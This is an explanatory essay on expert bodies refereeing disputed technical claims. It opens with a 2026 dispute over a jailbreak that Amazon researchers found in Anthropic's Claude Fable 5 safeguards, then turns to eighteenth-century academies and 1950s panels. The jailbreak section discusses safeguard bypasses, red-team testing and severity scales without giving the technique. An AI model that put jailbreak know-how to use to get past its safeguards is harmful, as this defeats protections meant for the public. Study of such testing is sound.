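# Independent expert bodies as referees of disputed AI safety and capability claims

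## What it means to referee an AI developer's claim

Ministers, courts, investors and the public often face technical disputes they cannot judge. One old remedy is to ask an expert body, meaning any standing or temporary group of specialists that judges a technical question for others. Some are learned societies, which are self-governing associations of scholars that choose their own members, such as the Royal Society in London or the US National Academy of Sciences. Others are panels that a government convenes for one question and then disbands. An expert body referees when it examines a disputed technical claim and gives a reasoned verdict for outsiders to rely on. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now make claims about those systems that bear on national security and public safety. In June 2026 a dispute over such claims took a commercial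 AI model off the market for nearly three weeks.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with much heavier safeguards.

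Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way around those safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call on another subject. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad,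 could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them, and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The official reason for the restrictions was thin. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' account of his letter in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg's reporters, who also saw a copy, wrote in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* that he cited the relevant laws but gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts are probably right, if Lutnick named the category of danger that the law covers and offered no facts about these two models.

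One unnamed official told Axios that no other company's model passed the bar Mythos had set, so the others did not count as national security threats. Another, also unnamed, complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had distributed the model knowing it could be jailbroken. Fortune (2026) relayed a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter with it.

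Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor flaws that were already public knowledge and that other available models could find without a bypass. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, and said that a rule requiring a recall over one narrow jailbreak would therefore halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic added that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that officials knew of the release and did not object.

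More than 80 cybersecurity specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter on 14 June asking for an end to the restrictions. Anthropic had shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked what analysis had preceded the order. Duncan (2026) noted in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that the government had by then offered no official explanation.

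The affair ended in a settlement. Commerce let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. By Anthropic's account, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to a Lutnick letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The affair also affected OpenAI, which delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

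Neither side gave up its reading of the facts. Anthropic still held that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. When members asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's unit for testing AI models. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. Both sides thus cited the same testers, and only CAISI's own published findings could show which side it supported. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, said of the standoff in June that "we have no neutral way to settle it",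 and this still applied after the standoff ended.

### Capability claims and safety claims

A capability claim is a developer's statement about what an AI system can or cannot do. For example, Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system, or the way the company runs it, keeps a stated risk below a stated level. For example, Anthropic said on 12 June that its layered defences make the risks of Fable comparable to those of models already in use across the industry.

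Safety claims are usually much harder to prove than capability claims. One successful demonstration proves that a system can do something, but safety claims usually depend on showing that it cannot, and a failed attempt may only mean that the tester lacked skill or time. Before the launch, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. This is some evidence that the safeguards work, but not proof, and Anthropic itself wrote that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. A safety claim also covers much besides the model, such as how fast the company's staff notice an attack and shut it down.

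In the Fable case the technical disagreement was fairly narrow. By 30 June at the latest, Anthropic had conceded that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard, but it denied that the bypass gave an attacker anything that other models did not already offer. That is a testable claim about capability. Anthropic reported that several less capable models identified the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its lightweight Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. A neutral tester with the report and ordinary accounts on those other models could have repeated the comparison. A referee could also inform the decision about whether a narrow bypass justifies a recall, but that decision depends on how much risk a country is willing to bear, which expertise in computer security does not settle.

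A tester would also have needed a scale for rating the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic pointed out afterwards that the AI industry has no agreed scale for this, whereas software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for ordinary flaws. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many distinct offensive tasks it opens up, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could get hold of it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these. A common scale would make a referee's work far easier, though some of the companies drafting this one would have their own products graded by it.

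### Why outsiders cannot check

Outsiders could not test Fable between 12 June and 1 July because the model was offline. Mythos is always closed to most people. Anthropic opened the first version in April to 12 companies and later to about 40 more, which it picked in consultation with US security agencies. Even government testers may depend on the developer's goodwill for access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI, which had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release, did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, and that Anthropic had not explained why.

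Secrecy is defensible here, because publishing a working jailbreak also gives it to attackers. But a company or department could use the same defence to hide a weak case, and an outsider cannot tell whether it is doing so.

Money and skill are scarce outside the companies. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, and that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the firms that build them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, receives computing credits from the developers it works with. Hatheway's is an opinion article arguing for independent institutes, but the Fable launch is consistent with her account. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers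 and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which few universities could match.

AI systems can also change before a panel finishes assessing them. The Fable 5 that came back on 1 July had the same name as the Fable 5 of 9 June but a new classifier, so the safeguards in dispute had changed. A panel that began work on the day of the order and took a month would have reported on safeguards that Anthropic had already replaced.

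### Refereeing and its neighbours

Peer review and refereeing share a vocabulary and are easily confused. In peer review, a journal editor asks a few specialists whether a manuscript should be published. They generally take the manuscript's data as given, and they advise the editor, not the public. Reviewers of Amazon's report could have said whether the method was sound, but they would not ordinarily have rerun the tests, let alone ruled on whether another company's product was safe to sell.

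Regulators can enforce their decisions. Lutnick could threaten criminal and civil penalties, whereas a referee can only persuade, and someone else decides how to act on the verdict. A single department can do both jobs. According to Kessler, his bureau issued the order, while CAISI was responsible for assessing models. Regulators also have to weigh matters that no technical inquiry can settle, such as trade and diplomacy.

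The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gathers published studies on climate science and states what they jointly support. This method depends on an existing literature. When Lutnick's letter arrived, Fable 5 had been public for three days and almost nothing had been published about it. A referee in that position has to examine raw evidence and, where it falls short, run tests.

An auditor checks conduct against a written rule. Anthropic's policy, for example, is to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can investigate jailbreaks. An auditor could establish from the company's records whether it follows this policy. Whether the policy helps to catch attackers is a technical question, and a company can comply with a rule that does no good. The difference between compliance and effectiveness matters for the audit and standards bodies that various people now propose for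 AI.

### Credibility, legitimacy and track record

Since a referee cannot compel anyone, its influence depends on what people think of it. Credibility is the belief that a body's verdicts are technically right. Legitimacy is the belief that the body has the right to judge and does so fairly. Both depend on the audience, so a body may have them with some groups but not others. A track record consists of the past verdicts that later evidence has confirmed or refuted. A body's reputation can differ from its track record, because few people may know about a good record and a high reputation may be untested.

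The Commerce Department claimed a legal right to decide the Fable case, but many security specialists thought it was wrong on the facts. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, also questioned the legal right, telling Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic, by contrast, enlisted a cybersecurity expert, whom Axios does not name, but the administration viewed the person as a "radical Democrat". That label gave the administration a reason not to listen, though it had no bearing on whether the expert had read the evidence correctly.

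Such suspicion came easily because almost everyone who gave a verdict on the bypass had a stake in the answer. Anthropic was defending its product. Amazon, which had reported the model, was a major investor in Anthropic. The administration had been at odds with Anthropic since the winter, and the two sides were already in court. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, trace that dispute to the company's refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models.

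No one had much of a track record on the point at issue, either. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, so there were no earlier verdicts to compare with what happened later. The settlement left little evidence for the next case, because Anthropic blocked the technique before the model returned, and nobody will now learn whether the original version would have done serious harm had it stayed up. Any body that judges safety claims will face the same problem, because people who act on its warning remove much of the evidence that could have shown whether the warning was right.

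How have expert bodies in other fields come to be accepted as judges of disputed technical claims, including by people their verdicts hurt? And could any body, existing or new, gain that acceptance as a judge of AI developers' claims, when the developers control the systems and most of the data, and employ many of the people who could check the claims?

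## Learned societies as judges in the eighteenth century

In 1699 Louis XIV gave the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris its first rules, which required it to judge inventions. For the next 94 years its members examined pumps, locks, ships' gear and, in one famous case, a medical treatment, and their opinion could help decide whether an inventor got a monopoly. The Royal Society in London refused to act as a judge. Some of the oldest evidence on how experts win and lose acceptance as judges comes from these two societies and from the British Board of Longitude's long quarrel with the clockmaker John Harrison.

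### How the Paris Academy examined an invention

The Academy was founded in 1666 and at first did research as a group. McClellan (2007), in *L'Académie royale des sciences (1666-1793)*, attributes the failure of that plan partly to a shortage of money but mainly to members who wanted credit for their own work. Under its 1699 rules, the Academy gave up collective research and had to "examine and judge" what its members and other scholars produced. Delaunay (2013), in *La pensée technique de l'Académie Royale des Sciences (1699-1750)*, explains the two articles that dealt with inventions. Article 31 required the Academy, when the king ordered it, to examine any machine for which someone sought a royal privilege, an exclusive right and forerunner of the patent. Article 34 covered inventors who came to the Academy on their own initiative.

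Inventors presented machines, models or drawings at the Academy's twice-weekly meetings in the Louvre. Dudzik, in *Inventors and the French business environment (1791–1798)*, writes that members at first gave their verdict on the spot and that the Academy began naming commissioners in 1710. The director usually chose two or three, and eight or more for especially important matters. The commissioners then tested the invention by calculation or experiment and wrote a report. Baudry (2019), in *L’examen savant des inventions*, finds that these reports usually described the device, gave the tests and calculations, listed earlier devices of the same kind and ended with a judgement. The two main criteria were usefulness and novelty.

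In June 1752, for example, commissioners reported on a pump by Nicolas Tilhaye, a pump-maker from Rouen. They had watched two men work it beside a well in a garden off the rue Saint-Honoré. It raised water from 15 feet down and pushed it through 200 feet of leather hose up to a window of the tallest building. The commissioners noted that the Roman architect Vitruvius had already described such a machine, and praised Tilhaye's copy as carefully and solidly built.

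The commissioners read their report to the Academy, which almost always adopted the conclusions, so in practice two or three people spoke for the whole body. Members voted only in exceptional cases, by simple majority. Honorary members, who were often ministers or naval officers, and the salaried "pensioners" could vote, and associates could vote on scientific questions. McClellan counts 3,990 commissions on all subjects between 1699 and 1793, and an established academician sat on 12 to 15 of them a year.

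It is less clear how much an inventor needed the Academy's approval. McClellan writes that this approval was required for a patent. Baudry's *Examining inventions, shaping property* (2019) describes a longer process. The Bureau du Commerce, which advised the royal council on trade, ran the official examination with experts from the Academy. After the king granted a privilege, a high court such as the Parlement of Paris had to register it. The Parlement then asked the Academy as a body whether the invention was new and useful. Inventors often went to the Academy first, hoping that an early endorsement would ease the later stages.

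The Academy could use this procedure to oppose a decision the king had already made. In 1752 the Parlement consulted it about a royal privilege that Louis Petit and Nicolas Prévost held for a machine that sawed stone and marble. The academicians found the same machine in their collection of models and in their published volumes, and concluded that the Parlement could not register the privilege.

The same few people took part in several of these stages, so the stages were not independent checks. Dudzik relates that in 1785 the mathematician Alexandre Vandermonde, acting as a member of the Academy, partly recognised the claim of an inventor called Rossignol and then, as a member of the Bureau, rejected it.

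### How often the Academy approved

By Delaunay's count, the Academy received 927 requests to examine an invention between 1699 and 1750. Dudzik reports this figure as the number of privileges granted, but Delaunay was counting requests. The royal administration sent 176 of the requests, and inventors submitted the other 751, about four in five, themselves. This suggests that the Academy's approval was worth having even when no law required it.

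Demand for the Academy's judgments then grew. Baudry counted the inventions that reached the Academy from 1750 to 1835, the reports on them and the opinions in those reports. He classed every opinion short of approval as negative. The percentages below are calculated from his counts. The shares he prints for reports in the first and last periods, 58.1 and 31.5 percent, do not match those counts.

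| Period | Inventions presented | With a report | Favourable opinions | Other opinions | Favourable, as share of opinions | Favourable, as share of all inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–1770 | 657 | 412 (63%) | 173 | 231 | 43% | 26% |
| 1771–1793 | 1,272 | 619 (49%) | 271 | 333 | 45% | 21% |
| 1796–1815 | 655 | 273 (42%) | 159 | 110 | 59% | 24% |
| 1816–1835 | 576 | 150 (26%) | 96 | 52 | 65% | 17% |

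Under the monarchy, slightly under half of the opinions that inventors received were favorable. In the two decades before the Academy closed in 1793, just over half of the inventions submitted to it never led to a report.

The approval rate among opinions rose after the Revolution, but this is weak evidence that the judges had become more lenient, because over the same years they reported on a shrinking share of submissions. Commissioners may have dropped poor proposals and written up the ones they liked. The engineer Claude-Pierre Molard sat on 66 commissions on inventions between 1815 and 1835, and only 26 of them produced a report. By not reporting, the Academy avoided a quarrel but gave the inventor no judgment to answer. The writer Yves Guyot complained in 1867 that the Academy ran the funeral service for ideas: it appointed a commission, kept the papers and let the matter lapse out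 of public view.

### The inquiry into animal magnetism

The most famous inquiry of the period concerned a medical treatment. Franz Anton Mesmer, a physician who had made his name in Vienna, moved to Paris in 1778. He taught that an invisible fluid, which he called animal magnetism, runs through all living bodies and that obstacles to its flow cause illness. He claimed that a practitioner could direct the fluid with touch, gestures and iron rods. Patients sat around a covered tub, and some fell into convulsions, or "crises", which Mesmer thought helped cure them. The treatment was fashionable by 1784, when Louis XVI ordered an investigation.

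The king appointed four doctors from the Paris Faculty of Medicine, including Joseph-Ignace Guillotin, and added five members of the Academy of Sciences at the doctors' request. These were Benjamin Franklin, then the American envoy to France; the chemist Antoine Lavoisier; the astronomer Jean-Sylvain Bailly, who drafted the report; the physicist Jean-Baptiste Le Roy; and Gabriel de Bory, a naval officer. Five members of the Royal Society of Medicine ran a parallel inquiry. Both groups studied the practice of Charles d'Eslon, a physician who had learned the method from Mesmer and then broken with him.

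Franklin's commissioners began by watching d'Eslon's group sessions, but with so many patients affecting one another they could not tell what caused the crises. D'Eslon wanted them to judge the treatment by its cures. They declined, because patients recover for many reasons, and looked instead for immediate physical effects that only a fluid could explain. They had d'Eslon magnetise them once a week and felt nothing they could attribute to the treatment. Results with patients were mixed, and the commissioners began to suspect that expectation was causing the effects.

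The commissioners designed trials that separated the treatment from the patient's belief in it. In Franklin's garden at Passy, d'Eslon magnetised one apricot tree and supplied a boy of about 12 whom he considered sensitive to magnetism. The commissioners blindfolded the boy and led him in turn to four trees that d'Eslon had not magnetised. The boy reported stronger and stronger effects and fainted at the fourth. At Lavoisier's house they handed a woman a series of ordinary cups. She had a crisis at the fourth, then drank calmly from the cup that d'Eslon had magnetised. In another trial, a practitioner hid behind a paper partition and magnetised a woman for half an hour while she chatted cheerfully. When he magnetised her openly, she had a crisis within minutes.

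Subjects thus had crises when they merely believed they were being treated, and showed no effect when they were treated without knowing it. In August 1784 the commissioners reported that they had found no evidence of the fluid, that imagination, touch and imitation explained the effects, and that the convulsions could be harmful. Their method was an early form of the blind trial, and later science has not found Mesmer's fluid either.

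The Royal Society of Medicine's commissioners also reached a negative verdict, but one of them, the botanist Antoine-Laurent de Jussieu, refused to sign and published his own report. He too attributed most of what he had seen to imagination, touch and similar causes. A few patients, however, had reacted when they apparently did not know that anyone was directing a rod at them, and he thought some real physical influence, perhaps bodily heat, might be responsible. He did not accept Mesmer's theory, but he argued that a few unexplained observations were a reason to keep investigating. He had made those observations under looser conditions than the blindfold trials.

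Mesmer protested to Franklin, and then to the Parlement of Paris, that the commissioners had tested d'Eslon's practice and not his own. The commissioners had a good answer about the fluid, since d'Eslon's principles matched the propositions that Mesmer had printed in 1779. Their answer was weaker on the question that mattered most to patients, which was whether they got better. The commissioners had not measured this, so they could not say how Mesmer's results compared with d'Eslon's or with those of ordinary medicine. The inquiry was careful, and correct on the point it tested, but Mesmer's pupils carried on magnetising patients for years, and many of the people who had felt the effects themselves went on believing in the treatment.

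### Resentment and the loss of the role

McClellan lists the Academy's rejections of Mesmer and of the scientific claims of Jean-Paul Marat, the future revolutionary leader, among its best-known refusals. It also made many lesser ones. The Academy turned people away without much courtesy, and it alienated a growing part of the public as the century went on. Its closed membership contributed to this. The working core of academicians in Paris rarely numbered more than 45 and largely chose its own successors, so artisans had no say in who judged their machines. Pensioners kept their places for 18 years on average, and family ties mattered a good deal.

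Roger Hahn's *The Anatomy of a Scientific Institution* (1971) treats the Academy as a body that had to reconcile scientific values with what society expected of it. Hahn follows it from the norms it set for French science, through the pressures of the last years before the Revolution, to its dissolution. On this view, the Academy's authority and its unpopularity both grew as the state relied on it more, because its verdicts mattered to more people, including many whom it disappointed.

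Critics accused the Academy of despotism, and in 1791 the National Assembly ended its role in protecting inventions. The new patent law treated an invention as its maker's natural property, so officials had to issue a patent to anyone who filed a description and paid a fee. The deputy Stanislas de Boufflers argued that nobody can judge an invention before people use it, and that consumers would judge better than experts. He told the Assembly that if it wanted critics, he could offer it two, "interest and experience". The revolutionary government closed the Academy in August 1793 and revived it two years later as part of a new National Institute.

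Baudry recounts that in August 1797 an inventor named Martinet, who had designed large carriages, wrote to the revived Academy as if its role had not changed. The Academy replied that it had no power in the matter and declined to examine his invention. Its members could still judge inventions, and they reported on 273 of the 655 sent to them between 1796 and 1815. But the Academy had lost its legal role, so its opinion no longer helped inventors get patents.

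The state had already brought back expert examination informally in 1796, when it asked a government advisory body to screen patent applications. This body, later called the Consultative Committee of Arts and Manufactures, included scientists such as André-Marie Ampère and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac. Officially the committee checked only whether a description was complete, but in practice it also commented on novelty and usefulness, at first secretly and later directly to the inventors. It could not block a patent, and 22 percent of those issued between 1796 and 1839 had first received a negative opinion. But between 1828 and 1839 about a fifth of applicants withdrew after the examination, though Baudry acknowledges that some may have had other reasons.

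The return of prior examination revived the old complaints. Christian Beck, a Paris tailor, protested in 1817 that the law had abolished it and that nobody had the right to reinterpret the law. Three years later Jean-Baptiste Souton accused the committee of trying to steal his invention. This kind of judging always raises that fear, because an expert cannot assess a secret without learning it. An AI referee would face the same suspicion if it asked to see unreleased models and internal records.

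### The Royal Society's refusal to judge

The Royal Society, by contrast, declined to act as a judge, at least in public. From 1752, every part of its journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*, stated that the Society had an established rule "never to give their opinion, as a body, upon any subject" that came before it. Publication meant only that a committee found a paper important, unusual or well presented. The authors alone were responsible for the facts and reasoning.

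*The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665–1965* (Moxham and Fyfe, 2017) traces the notice to a mocking review of the Society's journal, published in 1751 by John Hill, a botanist and actor whom the Society had refused to elect. Hill especially ridiculed a 1703 paper on hunters in Ceylon who waded up to their necks with clay pots over their heads and pulled ducks under by the feet. Until then the Society's secretaries had edited the *Transactions* privately, but readers assumed that the Society endorsed everything in it. The Society responded by taking over the journal, having a committee select papers by secret ballot without discussion, and printing its disclaimer.

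By refusing to judge claims, the Society avoided risking its reputation on any one of them and stopped promoters from using its name to sell their schemes. The committee vote also protected its officers from personal attack. The Society could publish generously too, and around 1800 it published about 65 percent of the papers read at its meetings. But outsiders who wanted to know whether a claim was true got no answer. The Society also still selected papers. A paper reached a meeting only if a fellow vouched for it, so most of the selection happened earlier and out of sight.

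The Society briefly tried the French method. In 1832 its president, the Duke of Sussex, praised the public reports of the Paris academicians, and the Society began to ask for joint written reports and to publish the favourable ones. Referees disagreed with each other and were too polite to publish anything short of strong praise. Within a year the Society had stopped requiring joint reports and publishing them.

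The Paris Academy was more cautious about judging its members' papers than outsiders' machines. In 1703 it printed an attack by the mathematician Michel Rolle on the new calculus of infinitely small quantities, which bitterly divided academicians. Seguin's *The Royal Academy of Sciences of Paris* describes how the next volume carried a notice that the Academy had never intended to adopt anything in Rolle's paper. The Academy risked little by giving a collective verdict on a pump, but one on the calculus would have set members against each other.

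### John Harrison and the Board of Longitude

The British state still needed technical verdicts, and for navigation it created a separate body to give them. Sailors out of sight of land had no reliable way to find their longitude, or east-west position. In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a solution and named commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, to judge the entries. The commissioners included admirals, politicians, the president of the Royal Society, the Astronomer Royal and professors from Oxford and Cambridge. To win the full prize, a method had to be "practicable and useful at sea" and determine longitude to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies.

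By the 1760s there were two leading approaches. The first was to carry a clock that could keep the home port's time through months at sea, for the navigator to compare with local time. Harrison, a carpenter by training, had worked on such clocks for three decades, often with money from the Board, and had finished a large watch, now called H4. The second approach, which many astronomers preferred, was to measure the moon's position against the stars and work out the time from printed tables.

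Harrison's son took the watch to Jamaica in 1761, and it performed very well. The Board would not accept the result, partly because nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough to check it. For a second trial, to Barbados in 1764, the Board sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to determine the island's position by observation. Maskelyne was a leading advocate of the lunar method, and Harrison's side objected to him in Barbados. After seven weeks the watch was off by about 39 seconds, within the two minutes the prize allowed.

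The Board agreed that the watch had kept time within the limit but did not pay the full prize. Under a 1765 act, Harrison would get half once he had explained the watch's mechanism to a panel of experts, and the rest only when other watches had proved as good. That year Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal, which made him a member of the Board. He tested H4 at Greenwich for ten months in 1766 and 1767 and reported that it was unreliable. Harrison published a furious reply, accusing him of bias and of running the trial unfairly.

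The Board had a serious case, because the law required a method that was useful in practice, and one superb watch that took years to build did not show that the navy could equip its ships with such watches. The lunar method also worked, and navigators used it for decades. But the Board spelled out its extra conditions only after Harrison had met the stated limit, and it gave the most sensitive tests to Maskelyne, whose reputation rested on the competing lunar method. Even if Maskelyne measured everything honestly, Harrison had no reason to trust the result. The Board could have avoided much of the dispute by settling the conditions before the voyage and finding another tester.

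Harrison finally bypassed the Board and appealed to George III, who had a later watch tested at his private observatory and took Harrison's side. In 1773 Parliament voted Harrison £8,750, but he never received the prize itself from the Board. By then James Cook was at sea with a copy of H4 made by another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, and he praised it highly when he returned in 1775. This was good evidence that a second craftsman could make such a watch, which the Board had wanted to know.

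### What the archives leave out

The surviving records document procedure well. The Paris Academy's secretaries kept a register for every year, usually of 300 to 500 leaves, which listed who attended, what inventors presented and what commissioners reported. Delaunay finds the registers from 1699 to 1750 uniform enough for statistical analysis. Historians can use them to count requests and opinions, and to see which academicians did the work.

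The registers are much weaker evidence of whether the Academy's verdicts were right. The Academy had little reason to follow a machine after rejecting it, so nobody can calculate from the registers how many useful inventions it refused or how many poor ones it approved. An approval rate of 43 percent could result from strict standards applied to good inventions or lax standards applied to bad ones. The Academy's publications are even more one-sided. The seven volumes of machines and inventions it published between 1735 and 1754 contain only those it had approved. Its yearly history was also selective, since the secretary, Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle, could leave out a colleague's work that he thought unimportant, as Seguin shows.

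Other gaps in the records hide the influence judges had in private. The French patent archive contains successful applications but not those that inventors withdrew, so Baudry finds it hard to measure how far the committee changed people's minds. The Royal Society's minutes record only five referrals of a paper to an outside expert between 1780 and 1815. Yet Augustus Bozzi Granville, a fellow who had read those minutes, wrote in 1830 that the Society's committee was supposed to refer every paper to a competent member. Moxham and Fyfe think much of this advice was spoken and left no trace.

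The record is also distorted because the best-known cases, Mesmer's and Harrison's, are unusual. Mesmer had a large following and a theory that failed completely, while Harrison had a superb watch and the king's support. The typical case was closer to Tilhaye's pump, a modest device that two or three academicians tested in a garden one day and reported on in a few paragraphs. Inventors who accepted such a verdict had little reason to write about it, whereas Beck and Souton wrote angry letters, so the surviving letters probably make these bodies look more hated than they were.

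## Four modern expert panels and their verdicts

Four American panels reported between 1953 and 2000 on a packet of battery salts, computer translation, laser weapons and two studies of air pollution. Their verdicts are easier to check than the Paris Academy's because the panels published their reasons, their opponents answered in public, and enough time has passed to compare their conclusions with later evidence.

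### AD-X2, a battery additive

Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer in Oakland, California, sold a battery additive that he named AD-X2 in 1948. Car batteries at the time often failed through sulfation, in which hard crystals of lead sulfate build up on the plates and the battery stops taking a charge. Ritchie promised in his brochure that the additive would return about 70 percent of discarded sulfated batteries to service. Merle Randall, a well-known retired chemist from the University of California, had approved the claims and worked as Ritchie's consultant. Many customers, including experienced battery technicians, were convinced that the product worked.

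The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory now called NIST, had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. Its chemists found that AD-X2 was roughly 47 percent magnesium sulfate (Epsom salt) and 43 percent sodium sulfate (Glauber's salt), with water making up most of the rest. Chemists had known since 1902 that these salts do nothing for a battery, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's own history. Many customers disagreed, and Martin (2025), a historian at Durham University, relays the Bureau's explanation that the instructions told them to clean the terminals, top up the fluid and charge the battery slowly, which can revive a weak battery without any additive. Only a comparison with untreated batteries handled the same way could show whether the salts added anything.

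In 1952 the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, tried to end the argument with a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. Staff treated half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which. Afterwards a panel that included Ritchie's people inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. Electrical measurements showed no benefit either.

Before the test, Astin had written to Ritchie that he would expect him to concede if it did not show that the product was useful. Ritchie instead attacked a change in the procedure. He had wanted staff to draw off acid and add water whenever the fluid's specific gravity (its density relative to water) passed 1.280. AD-X2 made the fluid slightly denser, so under that rule staff might have handled the treated batteries differently from the others. Astin thought the two sides had agreed a few days before the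 test to a limit of 1.325 and the same treatment for every battery on a charging line, but nobody wrote this down. Ritchie later called the change a "ruinous deviation" and complained of nine others.

In December 1952, tests at a second laboratory seemed to support Ritchie. The staff of the Senate's Small Business Committee had asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for independent tests. The staff announced the results with a commentary by Keith Laidler, a chemist Ritchie had hired, who wrote that the tests completely supported the manufacturer. The press release left out a remark by James Beattie, one of the MIT team, that he could not connect the effect of AD-X2 with any benefit in normal use. The MIT tests had used very dilute acid, as found in a nearly flat battery. When the Bureau tried to repeat eight of the findings, it could confirm only one, that treated cells gave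 off smaller bubbles while charging. A plain mixture of the two salts behaved the same way as AD-X2.

The Post Office, relying on the Bureau's tests, stopped Ritchie's mail for fraud on 24 February 1953. Three days later the Postmaster General suspended the order at the request of Sinclair Weeks, the new Secretary of Commerce and Astin's superior. Weeks had been a director of a company that credited AD-X2 with reviving a battery it had already replaced for $1,300. On 24 March one of Weeks's assistant secretaries told Astin to resign. Weeks then told senators that the Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective", because it ignored "the play of the market place". Martin's *Acid Test* describes dozens of scientific organisations censuring the dismissal, and as many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave.

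Weeks now wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery work, as Astin had proposed before losing his job. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed on during the review. Weeks gave way on 17 April and agreed to let the Academy "have the final word" (APS News, *This Month in Physics History*, 2024).

Zay Jeffries, a retired vice president of General Electric, chaired the Academy's committee. NIST's history lists ten members, while Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) gives eleven. Eight of the ten came from universities or research institutes, including two eminent statisticians, and none worked for a battery maker. The committee had the Bureau's written reports, briefings from its staff and the evidence that Ritchie's company relied on. On 30 October 1953 it reported that the Bureau's battery testing was "excellent" and that the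 data supported the Bureau's view that AD-X2 was "without merit". It advised the Bureau not to test the product further.

The committee had also asked for one long trial. In July 1953 Bureau staff put a battery additive into three of six cells chosen at random from the laboratory's own power supply, and returned all six to service. After ten and a half years the treated cells had, on average, 3.5 percent of the capacity of the untreated ones. The experiment was tiny, but it covered the long everyday use that Ritchie's supporters said a laboratory could not reproduce.

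Ritchie nevertheless won most of his legal battles. The Post Office cancelled the fraud order in August 1953 because it could not prove that he meant to deceive anyone. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, brought its own case in 1954. After 103 sessions, its examiner ruled that the testimony of satisfied users counterbalanced the scientific evidence, and the Commission dismissed the complaint in 1956. It ordered Ritchie to stop only in 1960, after he began to advertise that the government had tested and approved AD-X2. A referee's finding that a product does not work does not show whether its seller lied, and a court or regulator may apply its own standard of proof even to the technical question.

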